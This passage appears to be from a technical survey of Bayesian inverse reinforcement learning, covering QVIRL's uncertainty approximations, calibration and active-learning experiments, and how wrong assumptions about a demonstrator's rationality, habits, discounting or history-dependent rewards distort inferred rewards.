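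Suppose the Q-values for staying and switching in L have means of 0.3 and 0.6, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The formulas give V*(L) a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The mean is higher than 0.6 because either action could be the better one.

The Bellman equation gives the reward for staying in L as Q*(L, stay) − 0.5V*(L). Its mean is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.87 = −0.13. Its variance is

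Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q,V) + γ² Var(V) = 1 − 0.69 + 0.21 = 0.52

so its standard deviation is 0.72. To calculate the covariance, Clark's method treats V*(L) as a weighted average of the two Q-values, with weights of 0.62 for switching and 0.38 for staying. These are the probabilities that each action is the better one. If the next state is random, the formulas average over the possible next states.

A simpler option is to replace the maximum with the Q-value that has the highest mean. In this example, the reward would then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut usually works well, but it overestimates the reward when the best next action is uncertain.

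### The likelihood and the loss

QVIRL also has to average the Boltzmann probability of each observed choice over the uncertain Q-values. This integral has no known closed form. For two actions, the approximation amounts to dividing the mean action gap by

√(1 + 3α²v/π²)

where v is the variance of the gap, and using the result in the ordinary Boltzmann formula. With α = 1, a known gap of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.574 for the better action. If the gap has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1, the probability is 0.565.

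For finite problems, the loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus the KL divergence between the implied reward distribution and the prior. This is close to the standard variational objective, but that objective averages the log-likelihood over q, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of each choice's average probability. A gap known to be 0.30 and an uncertain gap with a mean of 0.34 and a variance of 1 both give a probability of 0.574, so the likelihood part of the loss is the same for both, however many choices the observer has seen in that state. QVIRL could therefore remain too uncertain about gaps that the data determine well. This matters most when the demonstrator visits the same states many times.

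In continuous environments, the program evaluates the KL term on batches of transitions. Bajgar and colleagues recommend including some transitions from outside the demonstrations, such as the learning agent's own attempts, so that the prior also applies to those transitions. The user must choose a weight for the KL term. To keep the balance that Bayes' rule requires, the weight would have to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows.

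### Are the uncertainty estimates calibrated?

A method is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on the 100 random 8 × 8 grids they had used to check ValueWalk. They drew the true rewards from the prior, a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3 for each state, and set α to 2. The observer saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each. They used ValueWalk's 5,000 samples as the true posterior. For AVRIL, they chose the λ that had brought its results closest to ValueWalk's on ten other grids.

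| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL's intervals miss almost half of the true rewards, so it is badly overconfident. QVIRL's figures are close to ValueWalk's, but good coverage doesn't by itself show that a method has learned anything. Since the true rewards came from the prior, reporting the prior and ignoring the demonstrations would also give 90% coverage. The prior's average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43, because 25 choices provide little information about 64 rewards.

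The policies are better evidence of learning. Bajgar and colleagues scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. For each method, they found the best policy for the mean reward and a cautious policy that maximises the average return in the worst 10% of cases. The last two columns of the table show each policy's returns under ValueWalk's posterior.

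| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return | Return in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

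QVIRL's mean-reward policy did nearly as well as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's did worse than choosing at random. Caution raised QVIRL's return in the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the sampling error, and reduced its expected return by 17. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre. The best policy for the true reward scores badly in the last column because it doesn't avoid states whose rewards are still uncertain under the posterior.

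A smaller grid shows how caution can change a decision. The observer knew the reward of every square except one, which lay on a short cut to the goal. Under QVIRL's mean reward, the short cut was worth 8.0 and the longer route 5.2. When the agent valued the uncertain square at two standard deviations below its mean, the short cut was worth only 2.7, so the agent took the longer route.

### Action-dependent rewards and larger tasks

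QVIRL's main formulas are for state-action rewards, but the 100 grids had state-only rewards. The experiment presumably used the paper's version for state-only rewards, which puts the Gaussian distribution on the state values V* and, like ValueWalk, derives the rewards and Q-values from them.

The calibration results therefore cover 64 unknown rewards per grid. With five actions, a state-action reward would have 320 unknowns, and potential shaping would leave 64 directions undetermined even with unlimited demonstrations. A Gaussian can represent this kind of uncertainty, as the L and R example shows, but these experiments don't test whether QVIRL finds the right Gaussian. Even a successful test with rewards drawn from the prior would check only the calculation, not whether the prior suits real demonstrators.

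QVIRL did use state-action rewards in larger environments. For the lunar lander and a motorway driving simulator, the prior was a Gaussian process whose inputs were the state's features and the action. Its kernel multiplied a similarity between states by a similarity between actions. If every pair of different actions has the same similarity, this is equivalent to the prior r(s) + d(s,a) discussed earlier. For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, QVIRL used hand-specified similarities based on each action's direction of movement and whether it fires.

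In the lander and driving tasks, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL and two other imitation methods to match the demonstrator's performance, and its results varied less between runs. Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. All the methods did well once they had 15 landing demonstrations or 3 driving demonstrations.

The Atari tests used raw pixels and 20 demonstrations per game. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from pixels. The table gives average game scores and, in brackets, the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions in new trajectories. Behavioural cloning predicts actions directly, and IQ-Learn learns a single set of Q-values.

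| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 (−14.81) | 597 (−18.67) |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 (−12.43) | 740 (−8.99) |
| AVRIL | −5.2 (−8.79) | 658 (−18.62) |
| QVIRL | 19.7 (−2.09) | 701 (−5.19) |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted new actions much better, partly because it averages over uncertain Q-values, which makes its predictions less extreme. Its predictions were still poor. If the log-likelihoods are averages per action, guessing evenly among the six actions normally available in these games would score −1.79, better than any of the four methods. The game scores show that the agents imitate well, but a high score doesn't require accurate rewards, since behavioural cloning scored 19.1 on Pong without inferring a reward.

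### Choosing demonstrations for their information

An observer who can request demonstrations should ask for them where they will be most useful. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) measure usefulness by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from an answer. Suppose α is 2 and the first of two actions is equally likely to be better or worse than the second by 1. The demonstrator picks the first action with probability 0.88 if it is better and 0.12 if it is worse, so observing one choice gives 0.47 bits of the one bit needed to determine which action is better. If the actions are equally good under every plausible reward, observing a choice gives no information.

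Earlier rules could select questions that yield little information. Under a rule by Lopes and colleagues, the observer asks about the state where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states and α = 2. In the first state, the good action earns either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the bad action earns 1. In the second, each of the two actions independently earns 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9. The rule scores the states 1.0 and 0.86, so the observer asks about the first, where it already knows the best action. The demonstrator would almost certainly take that action whether it earned 5 or 7, so the answer would supply less than 0.001 bits of information, compared with 0.085 bits for a question about the second state.

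Under a rule by Kweon and colleagues, the learner requests trajectories where the predicted behaviour is most random. In a grid with a jail cell that the agent couldn't leave, it requested trajectories in the jail every time and gained no useful information. With either of the two rules that Bajgar and colleagues propose, the learner reached an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs.

One of their rules, Reward-EIG, seeks information about the reward itself. With state-action rewards, potential shaping limits what it can learn.

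The other rule, PAC-EIG, described earlier, is designed to gain information about where the agent's policy is wrong, which shaping doesn't affect. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, it loses no more than ε compared with the optimal policy. For each state and each alternative action, there are three possibilities: the policy's action is at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much.

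1. Sample tables of Q-values from the posterior, and group those that give the same classification in every state.
2. For each possible starting state, simulate the demonstrator's answers under the sampled Q-values.
3. Compare the probability of each answer within its group with its probability over all samples. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the information gain.
4. Ask for a demonstration from the state with the highest estimate.

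Bajgar and colleagues prove that this rule reaches its aim after a limited number of questions. If no policy is good enough yet, there must be a state where the current action has a probability of at least δ/N of being worse by (1 − γ)ε or more, where N is the number of states. While it is asking questions, the agent uses the action most likely to be optimal in each state. With k actions, that action has a probability of at least 1/k of being the best. The demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so an observation there is certain to have some minimum expected information gain. The initial uncertainty is finite, so this can happen only so many times. The expected number of questions is at most

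4 log(3) k³(k − 1)⁴N² / (δ(1 − exp(−α(1 − γ)ε))²)

The bound is extremely loose. With 100 states, five actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about nine trillion questions. On the 10 × 10 grids described earlier, also with α = 4, the version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met this standard within 50 questions. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the rule can't get stuck, as an earlier rule could in the jail example. The probability 1 − δ comes from the observer's own posterior, so the guarantee depends on the prior, the likelihood and an accurate approximation of the posterior.

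Rules of this kind need an estimate of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, which QVIRL provides and AVRIL doesn't. To include AVRIL in their 2026 comparison, Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and solve the MDP for each. They used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 five-step demonstrations on random grids. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

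In the lunar lander test, QVIRL started with one full demonstration, then received ten-step demonstrations from starting states selected from 100 candidates. Selecting these states with Reward-EIG or the value-at-risk rule gave much better results than selecting them at random. The test didn't include ValueWalk, so it doesn't show how much a more accurate posterior would have improved the selections.

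## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

The simulated demonstrators in the calibration tests followed the Boltzmann rule with the α that the observer assumed. Real people have habits, false beliefs and lapses of attention. If the likelihood misdescribes how a demonstrator chooses, even a perfectly computed posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward.

### A wrong rationality coefficient

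Scaling every reward scales Q* by the same factor, so the Boltzmann likelihood depends only on the product of α and R. Suppose the demonstrator in the L and R example has an α of 1 and the observer assumes 2. The observer must then halve the true reward, (0, −0.4, 1, 0.6), to (0, −0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to get the same likelihood as with an α of 1.

Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer with unlimited data and the wrong α still ranks all policies correctly. The error matters when the observer combines the inferred reward with an amount in known units. For example, with a toll of 0.5 on every switch, the demonstrator switches from L with probability 0.512. The observer with the halved reward gives the toll twice its true weight and predicts a probability of 0.401.

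The same toll would let the observer work out α from the change in behaviour, because it reduces the action gap in L by 0.25 and so lowers the log-odds of switching by 0.25α. Without a known change in reward like this, the prior determines the split between α and R. For example, if α has an exponential prior with mean 1 and the four rewards have independent standard normal priors, the central 90% of the posterior for α still runs from about 0.27 to 1.6 after unlimited demonstrations.

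Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this exponential prior on α and also learned the mean and spread of the reward prior from the data. Their earlier method fixed α at 1. On 24 × 24 grids with optimal demonstrators, the new method estimated α to be much higher than 1 and lost less value than the earlier one. Fixing α did harm here, despite the scaling argument, because the earlier method also fixed the scale of the rewards. Explaining nearly perfect choices with α = 1 requires large rewards, which are improbable under a standard Gaussian prior. Since the new method changed both priors, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning α.

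They also simulated demonstrators who chose at random among all actions within ε of the best. The fixed method had its lowest loss at an intermediate ε, where the demonstrators were about as careless as α = 1 implies, and the new method did better at every ε. Learning α didn't help enough with demonstrators who planned only a few steps ahead. No method found a better policy than theirs, because no single α describes someone who chooses well up to a horizon and ignores everything beyond it.

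### A habit that looks like a preference

Now suppose the demonstrator in the L and R example gets a reward of 1 for each step in R and 0 for each step in L, whether or not it switches, but has a habit of staying put and always acts as if each switch reduced its reward by 0.4. Its choice probabilities are therefore the same as before. An observer who assumes that each action has the same effect on reward in every state will again infer that switching reduces the reward by 0.4, and more data will only make the observer more confident.

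A helper that takes over the choices needs to know which account is right. At γ = 0.2, if the cost is real, moving from L to R and staying there loses 0.15 compared with staying in L. If the cost is only a habit, staying in L loses 0.25 compared with moving. Each choice has the same likelihood under both accounts, so observing more choices never changes the accounts' relative probability. The helper should therefore move if its prior probability that the cost is real is below 0.625.

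The data count against the state-only model as heavily as they did when the cost was real, even though the demonstrator's reward here has exactly the form that this model assumes. This happens because the likelihood doesn't account for habit. An observer who responded by letting the reward depend on the action would fit the data perfectly but infer the wrong reward. The rejected state-only fit puts R's advantage at 1.35 instead of 1, but the best action under its reward is correct in both states at every discount factor.

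Data from one environment can't count against the state-action model in this way. The theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch implies that if a policy depends only on the current state and gives every action some probability, some state-action reward reproduces it exactly. Suppose a demonstrator with no preferences presses the left of two buttons, which means "stay", 80% of the time. A reward of 1.39 for staying and 0 for switching reproduces this behaviour, while the best state-only reward predicts 50%. After 100 choices, the data are more than 100 million times as likely under the state-action reward.

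Swapping the buttons would expose the mistake, because the demonstrator would then switch 80% of the time. Changing the environment wouldn't expose the habit of staying put if the demonstrator acts as if switching carried a penalty of 0.4 in every environment.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy and which contains all of the person's biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that for any policy a helper follows, there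 is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. They consider deterministic policies, but similar constructions work for the L and R example. Every row of this table gives the same choice probabilities at γ = 0.5.

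| How the demonstrator chooses | Reward (L stay, L switch, R stay, R switch) | Best action in R |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule, planning ahead | 0, −0.4, 1, 0.6 | Stay |
| The same, acting as if each switch cost an extra 0.4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Stay |
| Boltzmann rule, considering only the next reward | 0, 0.3, 1.1, 0 | Stay |
| Boltzmann rule, seeking the lowest return | 0, 0.4, −1, −0.6 | Switch |
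| Fixed probabilities, whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Either |

Any program for a planner and reward that explain the policy can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The short-sighted planner and the fixed probabilities need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are always among the simplest explanations. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

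Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than these degenerate ones. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to quantify many such biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does require a programming language in which reversing a sign adds little to a program's length.

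A second discount factor would refute the third and fifth rows if the planner and reward had to stay the same, because neither row predicts any change in behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this refutation by defining the policy over every situation the person could face, so a fixed habit can specify what to do in each. No new environment could distinguish the other three rows from one another.

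### Building in assumptions about mistakes

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids this argument by assuming a planner. The standard version puts all its prior probability on the Boltzmann rule. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) spread the prior over a family of planners with recognisable human faults, and jointly inferred the rewards, beliefs, kind of planner, strength of discounting and α.

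One fault is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and days as steps, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110/2 = $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = $3.44, while $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = $3.23. A person who discounts this way therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who don't foresee this change of mind, from sophisticated ones, who do.

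In their example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. On the short route to a vegetarian café, a naive planner passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The observer saw three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, and assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. Without hyperbolic discounting in its model, the observer inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

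Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café. With so few people, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split, so it only weakly supports the model. The figure of 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the observer considers very noisy choices less likely. The method is most useful for keeping several explanations under consideration. If a noodle shop near the café is closed, the long route could mean the person was avoiding temptation, or that they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

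Later work addresses other ways the assumed model can be wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of someone who is still learning, whereas the earlier models assume that the person's policy stays fixed.

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, by Zheng, Liu and Ni, instead assumes that mistakes are rare but may be large. It gives each action its own reliability, α = exp(−z²), with a Laplace prior on z. Under this prior, most values of α are close to 1, but a few can be almost 0, and the actions with those values have little influence on the inferred reward. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reliability of each action and updating the reward with PolicyWalk.

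In the grid tests, 10% of trajectories had an α of around 0.1 and the rest had an α of around 0.9. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than the 2007 model and was better at detecting the unreliable trajectories. It also beat a version with a Gaussian prior on z, whose thinner tails don't let an action's weight fall as far. Another test used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. The training data included a few trips without passengers or with obvious detours. Of the methods compared, this one predicted ordinary trips with passengers best.

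Drivers without passengers, however, were looking for customers, not making mistakes. The method discards unusual behaviour whether it comes from error or from a different goal. It also wouldn't help with the habit of staying put, which affects every choice equally and so leaves no outliers.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the demonstrator's reliability varies by task feature instead of by action. A person demonstrating a task may overlook some features, so the robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on those features. It then assumes a high α for the features it asked about and a low α for the rest.

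Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. In one hand, she calls. If she judged from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she judged from his confident manner that she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could inspect her decision procedure could tell which judgement she made, provided they knew what the quantities in it stood for. That is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

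Armstrong and Mindermann call the remaining assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues make one when they treat the undiscounted value of lunch as what the person really wants. In the L and R example, the prior probability that the switching cost is real is another.

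### How far a small error can go

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates, given unlimited data. The model finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator's most probable actions are always the optimal ones. The habit of staying put meets this condition at γ = 0.5. It would not if the demonstrator acted as if switching carried a penalty greater than 1, because staying would then be its most probable action in L.

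Ranking all policies correctly is much harder, and the Boltzmann model does so only if α is its sole error. With the habit, for example, from L, switching at every step is worth 0.67 under the true reward and staying forever is worth 0. Under the inferred reward with a switching cost, switching is worth −0.13 and staying is worth 0, so the order is reversed.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of such errors as a distance between two rewards. Each reward is replaced by the smallest equivalent one, which removes potential shaping, and then scaled to length 1. The distance between the two scaled rewards is then halved, so it is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A halved distance of 0.5 means the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees. Mistaking the habit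 for a cost gives 0.36.

No continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards when the observed policy is slightly off, because two opposite rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, a demonstrator that gains almost nothing by choosing well may pick the same action with probability 0.501 under one reward and 0.499 under its negative. This is a worst case over all rewards, and a posterior would show the uncertainty. The result is less worrying for demonstrators with clear preferences.

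Their result on the discount factor is more surprising. If the observer assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the demonstrator's, it can infer a reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the truth. The problem is that shaping depends on γ. Suppose the demonstrator in the L and R example uses 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.45. The reward

(−0.1, 17.9, −21.5, −40.3)

then fits the behaviour, because very large rewards cancel almost exactly. At the correct γ of 0.5 they no longer cancel, and the best policy is to stay in L and leave R, the reverse of what the demonstrator prefers.

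Whether this happens depends on the prior. With independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1, such large rewards are practically impossible, and the centre of the posterior moves only from (−0.10, −0.10, 0.50, −0.30) to about (−0.11, −0.08, 0.51, −0.32). With a standard deviation of 20, the observer couldn't dismiss the large rewards, and more demonstrations wouldn't help. A state-only prior removes the danger in this example, because it permits no shaping except a constant. Assuming 0.45 would then make R's advantage look only 11% larger. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards can avoid their negative results, provided the true reward is among those that remain.

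They prove the same result for an observer who assumes the wrong transition probabilities, using rewards that depend on where each transition ends. Such an observer can therefore go badly wrong even with the right model of how the demonstrator chooses.

Villin and colleagues reach a milder conclusion for entropy-maximising demonstrators whose behaviour fits some reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from sampling error. If only α is wrong, the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and adding demonstrations does not remove it.

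### Rewards that depend on history

The observer can also be wrong about what the reward depends on. Suppose a robot's task is to bring coffee to an office. Entering the office earns a reward only if the robot is carrying coffee, so the reward depends on more than the robot's present location and action. Such rewards are called non-Markovian.

Suppose the robot passes through the corridor outside equally often with and without coffee. It turns towards the office 90% of the time with coffee and 10% of the time without, which is half the time overall. An observer who records only locations and actions can fit this frequency exactly and conclude that the robot is indifferent. The observer can detect the error only by checking whether earlier events help to predict the choice. Dependence on history can therefore refute a state-action reward even in a single environment.

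Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks the relevant history. For the coffee task it has three states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and finished. As the robot moves, the machine reads labels such as "coffee" and "office", changes state and outputs rewards. The robot's location and the machine's state together form an ordinary MDP, so the observer can compute Q* and the Boltzmann likelihood as usual. The data must include the labels seen before each action.

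The prior favours simple machines. Each entry in a machine's tables gives zero reward with probability 3/4 and leaves the machine's state unchanged with probability 3/5. With three machine states and two possible rewards, each nonzero reward or change of state divides a machine's prior probability by three.

Averaging machines makes little sense, so Topper and colleagues search for a single good one:

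1. Start with a random machine and solve the combined MDP.
2. Change some entries at random and solve it again.
3. Accept the new machine with probability min(1, L^(1/T) × P), where L is the ratio of the likelihoods, new to old, and P is the ratio of the priors.
4. Repeat, gradually lowering the temperature T and the number of entries changed.

The paper sets α to 50, so even similar machines have very different likelihoods. If the log-likelihood falls by 1,000, dividing by a temperature of 200 gives a likelihood ratio of e^−5, or about 0.007, so a factor of three in the prior still matters. The paper also uses the final temperature to choose the best machine, which gives the prior 50 to 300 times its proper weight. The chosen machine therefore isn't necessarily the most probable one, although the paper describes the method as finding the posterior mode.

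The table shows the best of three runs on each of three grids. In the third grid, one coffee machine makes strong coffee, worth 2 at the office, and the other makes weak coffee, worth 1.

| | Recharging | Coffee | Two kinds of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine states | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 of 25 steps | 100 of 100 steps | 300 of 100 steps |
| Machines tried per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
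| Demonstrator's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner outperformed the noisy demonstrator on both coffee grids. It recovered the machine for the simple coffee task exactly. For the task with two kinds of coffee, it got one transition wrong, in a situation that the best policy avoids. Topper and colleagues gave the learner the number of machine states and the possible reward values, and they did not compare it with other methods on these grids.

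In the recharging task, the demonstrator had to dry itself with a towel after touching water before it could earn the reward for recharging. The inferred reward machine gave the reward even when the agent was wet. Topper and colleagues attribute this to how few demonstrations showed the agent getting wet, and the extra weight on the prior may have contributed. The learner still scored 1.0 because its best route didn't cross water. On a grid where the short route crossed water, it would have walked through and recharged without drying off.
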